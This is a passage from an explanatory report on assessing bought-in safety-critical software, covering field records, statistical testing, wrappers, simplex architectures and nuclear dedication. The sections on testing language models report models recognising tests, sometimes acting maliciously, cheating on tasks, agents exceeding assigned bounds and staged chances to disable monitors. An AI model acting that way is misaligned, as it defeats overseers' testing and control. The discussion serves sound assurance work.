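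The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows N, the number of faults the software began with. Bishop and colleagues suggest estimating it partly from the software's size, but the buyer of a sealed product may not know the size either. If the software began with 100 faults instead of ten, the first bound falls from 540 years to 54.

Adding together the running time of 1,000 units also requires several assumptions. The units must run the same version, apart from repairs, and those repairs must reach every unit without introducing new faults. Users must notice and report failures, and their inputs must resemble the integrator's. Each unit must also run long enough to reveal faults that take time to develop. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance that any copy will last two hours. They also give the example of a leap-year fault. A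 program that mishandles 29 February could run without trouble from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and a thousand identical units would then all fail on the same day.

### When a field record counts

The integrator must decide whether a supplier's field record meets these assumptions. For commercial-grade dedication in the nuclear industry, EPRI lists four qualities to look for in an operating history.

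- **Documented:** Records show which models and software versions users installed, when and where. They also describe each problem and what the supplier did about it.
- **Sufficient:** Enough units have been in service for enough years.
- **Successful:** The error rate has settled, there are no critical errors, and the software is stable "other than feature changes".
- **Relevant:** Other users have similar hardware, software, settings and conditions, use the same functions, and run the product for similar periods.

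The last point, about running periods, addresses one of the problems with combining the operating history of several units. But EPRI gives no minimum number of units or years, so an engineer has to judge whether a record such as the ventilation controller's is enough.

EPRI's exception for feature changes looks too generous given Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, since new features are a likely source of new faults. An integrator should count only operating experience with the version it intends to buy, unless it can show that a change did not affect the functions it needs.

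### "Proven in use" and its critics

IEC 61508 also allows integrators to justify existing software by its service record, an approach called "proven in use". Guidance in the 2010 edition includes a table of the operating history needed for each SIL. The entries for functions that act on demand come from the failure-free formula, applied to the strictest failure probability in each band. At 99% confidence, they range from 460 demands for SIL 1 to 460,000 for SIL 4.

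Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their field records and claim a SIL. They describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system, which is more than enough for SIL 3 according to Ladkin and Littlewood's table. But the operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so everything it receives between starting and shutting down counts as a single input. Such a long sequence is unlikely to occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that future use will match past use.

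The mathematics requires only that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, so the claim that exactly the same inputs must occur again is too strong. A pollster can learn about an election from 1,000 voters without expecting only those voters to turn out. Showing that the distributions match would still be very difficult for an operating system in a new product.

According to Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, the standard itself accepted a looser match, requiring the new use to be "sufficiently similar" to the old. He invented a case to show the danger. A temperature sensor has run in 100 installations for up to a year each, with over half a million hours in total free of dangerous failures. In those plants, extreme heat is rare and leads to a shutdown, which resets the sensor. A new customer's plant reaches the same heat for several hours every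 day and keeps running. New supporting chips produce more error messages in these conditions, a storage area overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 would allow about one dangerous failure in ten years.

Both uses were within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could reasonably have called them similar. Half a million hours would have been enough for SIL 1 at 99% confidence if the profiles had matched.

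In Ladkin's continuation of the story, the supplier repairs the sensor, analyses its software thoroughly and collects another half-million hours without failure. A customer then asks for SIL 2, which would take at least three million such hours to demonstrate with 95% confidence. The supplier declines, and the customer buys from a competitor that has less field evidence but followed the development methods IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an apparent oddity that the standard sets a target failure rate for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves the rate this target implies.

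This inconsistency gives an integrator reason to be wary of treating a SIL certificate as a measured failure rate, but it does not make weak field evidence acceptable. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), Ladkin reported that the German national committee considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate. By 2015, an international project was working on new requirements.

### Testing a fixed classifier

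The retinal classifier from the previous section meets some of the statistical conditions better than a conventional operating system does. If its weights stay fixed and it processes each photograph separately, the same photograph should produce the same result every time, and each patient can count as one trial.

The hospital can obtain a realistic profile by testing the classifier on patients as they arrive at its own clinics. It should count patients rather than photographs, because two images of the same eye are not independent. The patients must not have contributed to the training data, and the developer must not have adjusted the model after seeing their results. A high score from another hospital may not carry over if that hospital uses a different camera or sees patients at an earlier stage of disease.

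The failure-free formula is less useful here, since even a good classifier will miss some cases. The hospital can instead calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. Suppose it tests 1,000 patients who need a specialist, and the classifier misses 80 of them. The observed miss rate is 8%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 9.6%. This is just enough to support a requirement to detect at least 90% of such patients.

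That evidence is much weaker for small groups. If 20 of the 1,000 patients had a rare form of the disease and the classifier detected them all, its true miss rate in that group could still be as high as about 14% at the same confidence. The hospital would have to recruit more of these patients to estimate the rate more precisely.

The accuracy of the oracle also limits what the hospital can claim. If specialists give the wrong answer for one patient in 100, the test cannot show that the classifier is wrong for only one in 1,000. A panel of specialists or a later examination can improve the reference answers, but costs more.

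Statisticians have extended conservative Bayesian methods to learned models. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* cites 2020 work by Salako that bounds the reliability of a binary classifier. But an assessor who cannot explain a model's weights has little white-box evidence for a strong initial belief in its reliability, so more of the evidence has to come from tests.

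Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is much harder to apply to a classifier. It assumes that the software contains a number of separate faults, which the supplier removes one at a time. When a classifier misses a haemorrhage, there is usually no single faulty weight that caused the error, so the number of faults, N, has no clear meaning. If the developer retrains the model to correct the error, many weights may change, and the new version may misclassify patients whom the old one classified correctly. Without evidence to the contrary, the hospital should treat the retrained model as a new one with no operating history.

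### Testing an open-ended model

Some of the obstacles to testing a general-purpose language model are manageable. The model may give different answers to the same question, but a tester can treat this variation as another source of randomness. Because its answers can also depend on what the user said earlier in a conversation, a tester can count the whole conversation as one trial, provided nothing carries over to the next.

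The operational profile is a more serious problem, because people can type anything and their habits change as they discover new uses. Some users will also deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail. A random sample of last month's conversations provides little evidence of how the model will respond to a user who tries 500 versions of a harmful request and keeps the one that works.

A score of 99% on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, does not establish that a learned model will fail 1% of the time in service. The tasks are rarely a random sample of what a particular integrator's users will ask, and the model may have seen some of them during training.

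A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This rise does not prove that the model behaves worse when it believes the situation is real, but there is some experimental evidence for the concern. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a model's internal signs that a situation was artificial, the model sometimes behaved maliciously.

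This undermines the formula, because p in the tests may no longer equal p in service. It resembles Ladkin and Littlewood's maintenance mode, except that nobody knows which details of the input cause the change. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying requests from real users, which should contain fewer clues. But the situations that worry safety assessors most, such as an opportunity to disable a monitoring system, may be too rare in ordinary records, so testers have to stage them, which makes them easier to recognise.

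Test results can also depend heavily on how attempts are scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, a factor of more than 20, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. These figures measure capability, not safety, but an integrator who counts failures must also decide what counts as a success.

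Wide use does not automatically make a model's operating history good evidence of reliability, because users may never notice answers that are plausible but wrong. A popular model may handle far more conversations than any industrial controller handles demands, which might satisfy EPRI's test of sufficient experience, but most of its errors could still go unrecorded.

An integrator can recover some of the statistical argument by narrowing the task, as with the model that turns a doctor's discharge notes into a letter for the patient. The hospital could draw 4,603 sets of notes at random from its own recent records and have a conventional program compare the medicines and doses in each letter with those in the notes. If the program can recognise every discrepancy and finds none, the hospital has 99% confidence that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains such an error. This result applies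 only to that model version, given the same instructions and notes like those in the sample, and it does not cover other faults, such as placing an urgent warning where the patient may miss it.

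## What do wrappers, isolation and restricted functions achieve?

When tests and field experience cannot show that a component is reliable enough, the integrator can design the rest of the system so that the component's failures do less harm. Bishop and colleagues recommend doing this before the architecture is fixed. For each candidate design, the team works out how every component, including the SOUP, could fail dangerously, then either adds defences against those failures or gathers evidence that they are rare enough to need none. The team also compares the designs' costs, including the cost of keeping the safety argument up to date while the system is in use.

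### Six architectural defences

Bishop and colleagues list six kinds of defence. The table shows how they apply to an invented controller that heats a tank of liquid and contains several bought programs.

| Defence | In the tank controller | Failure it stops | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | The bought display software has its own processor | A display crash that would disturb the heating | A wrong temperature on the display, which misleads the operator |
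| Wrapper | The controller can call only three of a bought library's 200 functions | Accidental use of an untested function | A wrong result from one of the three |
| Diverse components | Two suppliers' programs calculate the heater setting, and the controller compares them | A fault in one program | A fault that both programs share |
| Credibility check | The wrapper rejects a temperature that jumps 50°C in a second | An absurd value | A plausible wrong value, such as 80°C when the tank is at 95°C |
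| External interlock | A separate thermal switch cuts the heater's power at 110°C | Overheating, whatever the software does | Any danger that arises below 110°C |
| Watchdog | A timer cuts the power unless the program resets it every second | A frozen program | A program that runs on time and gives wrong answers |

Partitioning works only if the parts share nothing through which one could affect another. Two programs on one processor share its memory and processing time and rely on the operating system to keep them apart, so a fault in the operating system can defeat the separation. This is why IEC 62304, where it calls for segregation, also requires an explanation of how the separation works.

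Diversity is harder to achieve than it looks. *GURU* (2026), a paper on a system of learned agents for engineering work, calls it the established defence against faults that all identical copies share. But Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes and found no preferred way of protecting against such faults (*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*). Two teams can misread a requirement in the same way. With SOUP, the integrator may not know whether the components are diverse, because two products with different brand names can contain the same library.

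An external interlock avoids many of these problems because it need not contain any software, but it still has to work as a whole. For ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, a safety system includes everything that detects the fault, decides what to do and acts. It also includes supporting services, such as calibration, if their failure could impair the safety function. The tank's interlock therefore includes the switch, wiring, relay and the technician's regular test.

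A watchdog, like the "heartbeat" on the ventilation controller, detects only that a program has stopped. Bishop and colleagues also suggest feeding in test inputs while the system runs, which can expose some wrong results too if the integrator knows the right answers.

### Restricting what the component does

The integrator can also reduce how much the component has to do correctly. A controller with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible configurations. If the integrator fixes and locks all 20 settings, testers have only one configuration to examine, and operators cannot select an untested one.

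Disabling a feature gives weaker protection than removing it, because the code remains. If an integrator hides a menu option, a network command or a corrupted setting may still activate the code behind it. Usually only the supplier can build a version without that code. That version would be simpler, but it would have fewer users and a shorter operating history than the standard product, so the integrator would have less field evidence for it.

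Other restrictions limit the conditions of use. Bishop and colleagues mention operating procedures, recalibration and limits on how long the software runs at a time. A limit on running time would protect a plant from the counter fault that Daniels and Tudor described, in which a program fails on its 65,536th test. If operators restart the program every 10,000 demands, the counter never reaches that point. The integrator doesn't need to know about the fault, only to keep each run shorter than the runs the testers completed.

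These limits also narrow the safety argument. According to Butler and colleagues, a British nuclear plant can reuse an earlier justification of a commercial device, but this requires significant further work if the restrictions in that justification do not suit the new application. No restriction helps with a fault in a function that the integrator needs.

### How DUST-EXPERT reached SIL 2

The safety case for DUST-EXPERT combined several of these defences. Flour, sawdust and many other powders can explode inside a closed vessel, so engineers often fit a relief vent, a panel that opens as the pressure rises. DUST-EXPERT calculates how large the vent should be, and if it recommends one that is too small, the vessel could burst. The program also helps users choose between protective measures, and its database holds the properties of more than a thousand dusts.

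In *The Development of a Commercial "Shrink-Wrapped Application" to Safety Integrity Level 2*, Clement, Cottam and colleagues describe how Adelard developed the program from HSE's requirements. The team set the reliability target with a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident through the events that could cause it. The team assumed that failures of relief vents led to one death per 100,000 workers a year, which put the vent at SIL 1. Because the program could contribute to those failures, the team put it at SIL 2, or one dangerous result in 100 to 1,000 consultations. One reason for setting a stricter target for the program than for a vent is that a single fault in the program could affect every vent it sizes.

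The safety case contained six claims: that the program calculated correctly, that its results were accurate enough, that nobody could tamper with it, that later changes were unlikely to introduce errors, that failures would rarely go unnoticed, and that users would find it hard to make mistakes. It contained no claim about response time, because engineers consult the program at a desk.

Adelard wrote the application, with nearly 16,000 lines of Prolog for the core and about 17,500 lines of C++ for the screens. The SOUP was in the software underneath the application and in the tools used to build and test it. Bishop and colleagues described how each item of SOUP could contribute to a dangerous failure.

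| Component | Dangerous failure | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Windows | Fails to display a result or read a file | The user sees a crash or freeze |
| Prolog system | Produces faulty code | Static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests |
| C++ compiler | Produces faulty code, or fails to reveal untested code | The same |
| Toolbox for the formal specification | Lets the specification depart from the requirements | Acceptance tests, trial runs of the specification and proofs of safety properties |
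| The same toolbox | Gives a wrong expected answer during testing | The program is unlikely to contain a matching fault |
| The same toolbox | Misses errors in data types | Checks on the Prolog code |
| Automated testing tool | Fails to notice a failed test | Manual tests on another version of Windows, and tests by HSE |
| Prolog checking and coverage tools | Miss faults or untested code | Acceptance tests and statistical tests |

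Most of these defences operate during development. A compiler error matters only if it makes the finished program give a wrong answer, and testing that program can reveal the error without anyone examining the compiler. The defence for Windows is the exception, because Windows runs every time an engineer uses the product. That defence, as listed in the table, covers only failures the user can see, such as a frozen screen, and could miss a wrong digit.

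The developers designed the program itself to let users see wrong digits. A value appears in red when the user types it. Once the user moves on, the program reads the value and redraws the screen in green from its stored data. If the program has stored a 6 instead of a 5, the user can see the 6. The program also produces a printed record of the methods, data and results, independently of the screen software.

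Another design feature, interval arithmetic, guards against unstable calculations and some hardware errors. For each number, the program carries the value itself, a slightly lower value and a slightly higher value through the calculation. If the final interval is wider than 3% of the answer, the program displays it next to the answer.

Suppose a method divides 100 by the difference between two measurements, each of which could be off by 0.01. If the measurements are 10.00 and 5.00, the answer is 20, and the interval allowing for measurement error runs from 19.92 to 20.08, a width of 0.8% of the answer. If they are 10.00 and 9.90, the answer is 1,000, but the interval runs from about 833 to 1,250. Its width is 42% of the answer, so the user knows not to rely on the figure. A wrong formula could still give a wrong answer with a narrow interval.

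Adelard also checked the data. It printed the dust database in the same layout as its source book, compared the two by hand and found about 70 errors, mostly values in the wrong column and single wrong digits. Some of these errors would have led to wrong advice even if the program had calculated perfectly.

Finally, the team tested the whole product as a black box, running on Windows, with 3,800 pseudo-random cases: 2,400 for the basic calculations, which people use most, and 200 for each of seven specialised groups. Every result matched the expected one. Clement and colleagues say that 3,500 cases were needed for 95% confidence in their target of slightly under one error in 1,000. For a target of exactly one in 1,000, the failure-free formula gives 2,995 cases, and 3,800 passes give about 98% confidence.

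That confidence applies to the mixture of cases Adelard chose. If an engineer uses only one specialised group, its 200 clean tests rule out a failure rate above about one in 67 at 95% confidence, which is not enough for SIL 2. The groups run on the same underlying software, so the other 3,600 tests lend some support, but nobody can say exactly how much.

The expected answers came from an executable part of the formal specification. Adelard ran it on a different processor and operating system with different libraries, so a fault in Windows was unlikely to affect both the program and the expected answers. But the developers had derived much of the program from the same specification, so an error there could affect both. In two tests, the program and the specification gave matching negative answers because someone had chosen poor limits for those calculations. A credibility check that rejected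 negative results would have caught them.

When testing ended, the team knew of 31 faults and considered only one even remotely relevant to safety, a way to bypass the password on parts of the database. Testers also found that the program crashed if a user opened about 160 calculation windows in one session. Limiting session length would have avoided this crash.

The program also relied on its users. HSE's *Dust-expert* (1997), a circular to inspectors, explains that the calculations assume some expertise, and that users of the module on vessel strength must recognise when the simplifying assumptions are invalid. An expert may well notice an absurd vent size, but this defence is weak against a plausible wrong answer because, as Clement and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to trust a computer's numbers and rarely double-check them.

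### When a check is simpler than the component

A wrapper lets the integrator prove less about the component, but the integrator must prove more about the wrapper. Suppose a function may fail dangerously no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the integrator can justify a rate of only one in ten for the component. The integrator must then prove that the wrapper catches at least 99% of the dangerous outputs. This is worthwhile if the wrapper is a page of code that a reviewer can check completely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise argues for placing a monitor around a learned sensor, because this limits which parts of the system need a high degree of trust.

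A wrapper works only if it can recognise unsafe output more simply than the component can produce correct output. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this with sorting. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but another program can easily check its output by comparing each item with the next. Checking a million names takes 999,999 comparisons.

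A faulty program could still pass this check by returning a correctly ordered list of the wrong names. Sha therefore also restricts the fast program to rearranging the items, so it cannot add, delete or alter any. If it finishes late or returns the items in the wrong order, a slow but verified program sorts them instead. The system therefore gives a correct list whatever does the fast sorting.

DUST-EXPERT is harder to check. A wrapper can easily detect a negative vent size, but to detect a vent that is 20% too small, it would have to calculate the right size, which would take nearly all the knowledge in DUST-EXPERT. During testing, Adelard had the specification to check against. In service, the product relies on weaker checks and the user's judgement.

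Many control systems fall between these cases. It may be impossible to decide whether a steering command is correct, but a fairly simple calculation can often show whether the vehicle would still be stable after carrying it out. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. The check therefore only has to detect dangerous commands, and many mediocre ones will pass.

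### The simplex arrangement

Sha's simplex architecture applies this rule to control systems. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller stands by. Decision logic checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the simple one if the machine is about to leave the region where the simple controller can keep it safe.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller uses sophisticated software that was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

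The system must switch from the complex controller to the simple one while the simple one can still keep it safe, just as a car must brake well before it reaches a wall. Engineers therefore calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, called its region of attraction. A cautious estimate of this region is safe, but it makes the system switch unnecessarily, so the complex controller is in control less of the time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by providing several simple controllers and recalculating the safe region as conditions change. In the paper's experiments, this approach maintained safety when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by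 imitating examples.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out conditions under which such a system is safe:

- Any action that the check approves really is safe.
- From every state in some set, the safety software can produce a safe action that leads to another state in the set.
- The system starts in that set.
- The safety software is working within the conditions for which its designers verified it.

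The system carries out either an action the check has approved or the fallback action, and under these conditions both are safe. This proof requires no assumptions about the learned component, whose quality affects only how often the system needs the fallback. The check may reject safe actions without breaking the guarantee, although this makes the system less useful.

The hard work lies in showing that the conditions hold. An earlier design for self-driving vehicles, Perception Simplex, uses a conventional program to find obstacles in laser-scanner data. The program will always detect an obstacle of height y at a distance x if

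y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the program is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle from 40 metres away, but a 30-centimetre one only from 20 metres. If the vehicle has to avoid the smaller obstacle, it must travel slowly enough to stop within 20 metres.

This guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not whether it is a child or a cardboard box, and the only available response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues make the response less abrupt by having the safety software send the violated limits back to the learned software, which recalculates its action. The vehicle falls back on the safe action only if the new action also fails the check.

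Perception Simplex has its own obstacle detector because a check that relies on the same description of the scene as the component it checks will often fail when the component does. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that if learned perception software leaves a pedestrian out of that description, later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the physical world.

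The component must also be unable to interfere with the check. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between them. This requirement matters more when the component is an AI agent, a model that takes actions through other software. In several incidents in 2026, agents acted outside their assigned bounds. An instruction to stay within limits is not a wrapper, because it relies on the untrusted component to follow it.

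### A learned model that proposes an infusion rate

Suppose a learned model controls an infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure. Every minute it reads the patient's measurements and proposes a rate. A doctor has set a range of 2 to 10 millilitres an hour. A small conventional program rejects any rate outside that range and any change of more than 1 millilitre an hour from one minute to the next.

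The checking program is far simpler than the model. The model outputs a single number, and the program needs only a few comparisons to decide whether that number breaks a limit. An engineer can read the whole program and test every boundary, and this work doesn't grow with the size of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of design, in which the learned component remains untrusted.

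The limits do not ensure that the rate is right for the patient. If the patient needs 3 millilitres an hour and the model gradually raises the rate to 9, the limits allow every step. The doctor must therefore be willing to accept any rate in the range for as long as the model might maintain it. A narrower range makes the worst case safer but leaves the model less room to adjust the rate to the patient's needs.

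A simplex arrangement can do better by monitoring the patient as well as the model's output. If the blood pressure leaves a range the doctor has chosen, a simple controller takes over. Since stopping the pump could be dangerous, this controller could return to the last rate a nurse set or follow a conventional formula. The drug already in the patient's blood will keep acting for a while, so the controller must take over before the pressure becomes dangerous. The check also needs its own pressure sensor, because otherwise a faulty reading would cause errors in both the model's output and the check.

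Hospitals already use pumps with an operator nobody can verify. In Sha's example, a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient may be confused or in severe pain, but the pump as a whole must be safe whatever the patient does.

### A learned model that writes clinical advice

Now suppose a model answers patients' questions in free text. A patient who feels dizzy after starting a new medicine asks what to do, and the model replies, "Skip tonight's dose and see how you feel tomorrow." This advice could be sensible for one patient and fatal for another. To tell which, a checker needs the patient's history, the drug's properties and the meaning of the sentence. That is most of what anyone needs to write good advice, so the check is no longer much simpler than the task.

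A filter that searches for forbidden words is simple enough to verify, but dangerous advice can contain only ordinary words. Advice may also be dangerous because it omits something, such as an instruction to call an ambulance.

The integrator could instead have a second language model review each reply. A conventional safety shield usually enforces a formal condition, whereas a review of meaning gives only probabilistic assurance, which depends on how well its designers have calibrated the review. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this distinction in proposing checks on changes that AI agents make to cloud computing systems.

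Suppose the first model gives dangerous advice in one reply in 1,000, and the reviewing model misses one dangerous reply in ten. If the two models' errors are unrelated, one reply in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If both models learned the same misconceptions from similar text, the reviewer might miss half of the dangerous replies, which would raise the figure to one in 2,000.

The integrator would have to measure how often the reviewer misses dangerous replies that the first model actually produces. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 300 of them would mean examining about 300,000 replies. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 2% of good replies, clinicians will see about 22 false alarms for every real one, and they may begin to approve flagged replies without reading them closely.

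The integrator must therefore justify relying on a second model that is as hard to inspect as the first. The second model may still be worth having, because fewer dangerous replies would reach patients. But the integrator can justify its effect only by measurement, with all the difficulties of testing an open-ended model, and cannot prove it in the way that is possible for the infusion limits.

Research prototypes such as Jäger and colleagues' robots give little guidance here because their checks apply to positions and movements. They also cannot show how often a check would fail in a product with thousands of users. A supplier that offers a model with an output check should be able to state how many unsafe outputs the check caught and missed in realistic cases, and how many good outputs it blocked.

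Engineers must also define what is unsafe before they can build a check. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck. Even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until engineers specify the context and the operating conditions.

The integrator can avoid part of the problem by restricting the output. For example, the model could select each reply from 200 statements that clinicians have approved, and a simple program could confirm that the reply is on the list. This would rule out invented doses and strange instructions, although the model could still select the wrong statement for the patient. If no statement on the list answers a question, the system could refer the patient to a clinician.

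A hospital could also have a clinician approve every reply. The integrator would then need evidence that a busy clinician reading fluent, usually correct text will notice the occasional dangerous sentence.

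## What does a supplier audit establish, and what if the supplier refuses?

A wrapper helps little when checking the output takes as much knowledge as producing it. The integrator then needs better reasons to trust the component itself, and much of the evidence is at the supplier's premises. In the nuclear industry, the integrator collects this evidence through a commercial-grade survey.

A survey can show that a supplier reviews its code, tracks versions and investigates complaints, but not that the product is free of faults, because careful suppliers also make mistakes. The integrator can survey a supplier only if the supplier agrees.

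### The reactor safety controllers

The last and most demanding example in EPRI's 1996 guideline concerns the system that responds to reactor accidents. Among other functions, it starts emergency cooling, closes the main steam lines and sprays water inside the containment building. Four channels of instruments compare plant measurements with set limits and send the results to two trains of logic, each of which operates its own pumps and valves.

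The utility replaces its obsolete equipment with programmable controllers. It keeps the four channels and two trains but uses the same model of controller throughout, so one software fault could affect them all. Operators can also start every function by hand, using switches and displays that do not depend on the controllers.

The utility's first choice is a controller that the plant already uses for a job unrelated to safety. The published specifications look suitable, but the survey team has great difficulty getting the information it needs to review the design and its development. When the supplier repairs a unit, it also installs the latest firmware (the software built into the device) without telling customers enough to assess the changes. The nuclear market is small, and the supplier isn't interested in making special arrangements. The utility rejects the controller for this use, although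 nobody has found a fault in it.

The utility then screens suppliers more thoroughly and finds a controller widely used in factories and process plants. Its maker will share detailed information if the utility signs agreements to protect that information and pays for the extra work. This supplier too installs the latest firmware in new and repaired units, and it won't keep supplying the version that the utility has dedicated. But it will report every change in enough detail for the utility to assess it.

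After some preparation, the survey team spends a week at the manufacturer's site. It reviews the quality programme, the development process, testing, the handling of problem reports, and the hardware and software architecture. It also reads samples of code and carries out a thread audit, as the ventilation controller's reviewers did. The team examines version control especially closely, because EPRI calls it a recurring problem with digital equipment. For example, it checks whether the supplier can recreate a particular software version, and whether technicians repairing units at customers' sites follow the same rules as the factory.

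The utility expects to use this controller elsewhere in the plant, so the team also examines a few extra modules and configurations. This adds little to the cost, and the utility will not have to repeat the survey for each new use.

### Old code with few records

The survey finds a strong, formal software quality programme, but much of the controller's basic software predates it. Few documents show how the developers checked that software. For instance, they reviewed one another's code but did not record the reviews.

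To make up for the missing records, the team interviews key staff about how they designed the old code, how it changed and where customers have used it. The team also compares the code's original requirements with those of the reactor system. It examines how the supplier moved the code to the current hardware and whether the supplier considered what new kinds of failure reuse might create. Reuse led to such a failure in Ariane 5, which was lost after software from Ariane 4 met a condition that the earlier rocket had not produced.

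The team learns that the developers used to follow essentially the same steps as they do now, but less formally. The old code has run in successive versions of the controller, including on the hardware the utility plans to buy. The supplier now makes all changes under the formal programme and retests the software after each one. The records of recent changes are complete apart from minor omissions.

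Interviews are weaker evidence than records made at the time, because engineers forget and few will volunteer that a review was careless. The team can check some of their answers against the code, the recent records and customers' problem reports, but it cannot find out what the unrecorded reviews covered. The operating history does not fully make up for the missing records either, because a controller in a factory may never receive the combination of inputs that a reactor accident would produce.

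The utility therefore continues its own analysis. It finds that the controller detects certain internal faults and records them in its memory, but nobody will know unless the customer's program reads the record and raises an alarm. The utility adds a requirement that the program do so. It considers a software failure that disables all the controllers very unlikely, but still checks whether operators could cope with one. It concludes that they could handle the accidents in question with the manual switches.

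The supplier's process does not fully comply with Appendix B, mainly because its documents are incomplete, but the utility accepts the controller on the combined evidence. In this example, the utility could do without records that were never made because the code and the people who understood it were still available, but it needed the supplier's cooperation.

### Accepting a certificate in place of a survey

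Many real suppliers behave like the first one. In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2022), a July meeting transcript, NRC engineer Dinesh Taneja explained that a utility might want only a handful of recorders or controllers, and that most manufacturers were very reluctant to open their development work to a customer placing such a small order.

Some of the same manufacturers were already opening their designs to independent firms, which they paid to certify their products against IEC 61508. They did this to win business from oil, gas and chemical companies, which buy a lot of safety equipment. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, proposed that nuclear plants should be able to use these certificates too. Its guidance, NEI 17-06, explains how.

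The NRC endorsed NEI 17-06 in Regulatory Guide 1.250, issued in November 2022. The NRC's draft of the guide, *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022), which its advisory committee reviewed that September, treats accredited SIL certification as a form of commercial-grade survey. A dedicator can therefore use a certificate to verify the dependability characteristics, but must still verify the physical and performance characteristics in the usual way.

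This route involves several organisations, each of which checks another's work.

| Organisation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Designs and makes the product to meet IEC 61508 | Yokogawa |
| Certifying body | Examines the design, manufacturing, quality control and failure data | Exida |
| Accreditation body | Checks that the certifying body is competent and follows its procedures | ANAB, the US national accreditation board |
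| Dedicator | Confirms that the certificate is valid and suits the intended use, and tests the product | A utility or specialist firm |

The dedicator also has to dedicate the certifying body's work, as if the certificate were another commercial product. Under the draft guide, the industry should observe the certification process every three years. Several buyers can share this work if it covers all their needs and they all receive the records, but each buyer remains responsible for its adequacy.

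The dedicator has to check that the certificate covers the function the plant needs. An actuator, for example, may be able to hold a valve at any position, while its certificate covers only fully opening and closing the valve. A plant that needs to hold the valve half open could not rely on that certificate. The dedicator should also confirm with the certifying body that the certificate is genuine. Taneja told the July meeting that sellers had offered components on eBay with supposed SIL certification. The NRC did not endorse certificates from unaccredited bodies.

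### What the advisory committee asked

The committee advises the NRC through published letters, so what individuals say at its meetings is not necessarily its view. But their questions in 2022 exposed several weak points in the certificate route.

Dennis Bley, a consultant to the committee, said that a buyer relying on certification would not get as far into a supplier's internal processes as it would with a survey, and Taneja agreed. But the certifying body may examine the product more thoroughly than a small customer could. David Rahn of the NRC said that the certifier Exida used a checklist of more than 500 items. The buyer still learns less about how the product works, which again raises EPRI's concern about black boxes.

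When Rahn and a colleague observed ANAB's assessment of Exida in 2019, they found that ANAB covered management controls thoroughly but was weak on the technical requirements of IEC 61508. An auditor could have established that Exida's staff were qualified without looking closely at how they judged a product. ANAB strengthened its checks after the NRC raised the problem. This suggests that the industry needs to keep observing the auditors, because accreditation alone would not have revealed the weakness.

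At the full committee's meeting (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session*, 2022), Bley asked whether anyone had carefully compared the reliability of dedicated components with that of components made under nuclear quality programmes. Eric Benner, who led the NRC division responsible, cited no such comparison, although dedication had been a regulatory requirement since 1978. He said he had seen no sign of overall weakness in the failure reports that plants submit, and he called dedication a "huge success". Bley suspected that the data would be reassuring but thought someone should analyse it.

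The evidence for certified products was somewhat better. Andy Nack, NEI 17-06's main author, said that EPRI had compared the failure rates predicted in certification with field experience and found that the actual rates were generally lower. In one case the rate was higher, which led investigators to a manufacturing problem, and failures fell to the expected level after the manufacturer corrected it. Nack also said that certifying bodies have contracts that let them get this information from manufacturers. But users have no contractual duty to report failures, so the field data may be incomplete.

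Another member, Vicki Bier, asked about parts that someone might have tampered with before they reached the manufacturer. Taneja replied that the NRC requires plants to obtain parts from reliable sources, and that the industry is very aware of the risk. This describes the policy fairly, but a certificate for a product's design cannot show that every later shipment contains the same parts the certifying body examined.

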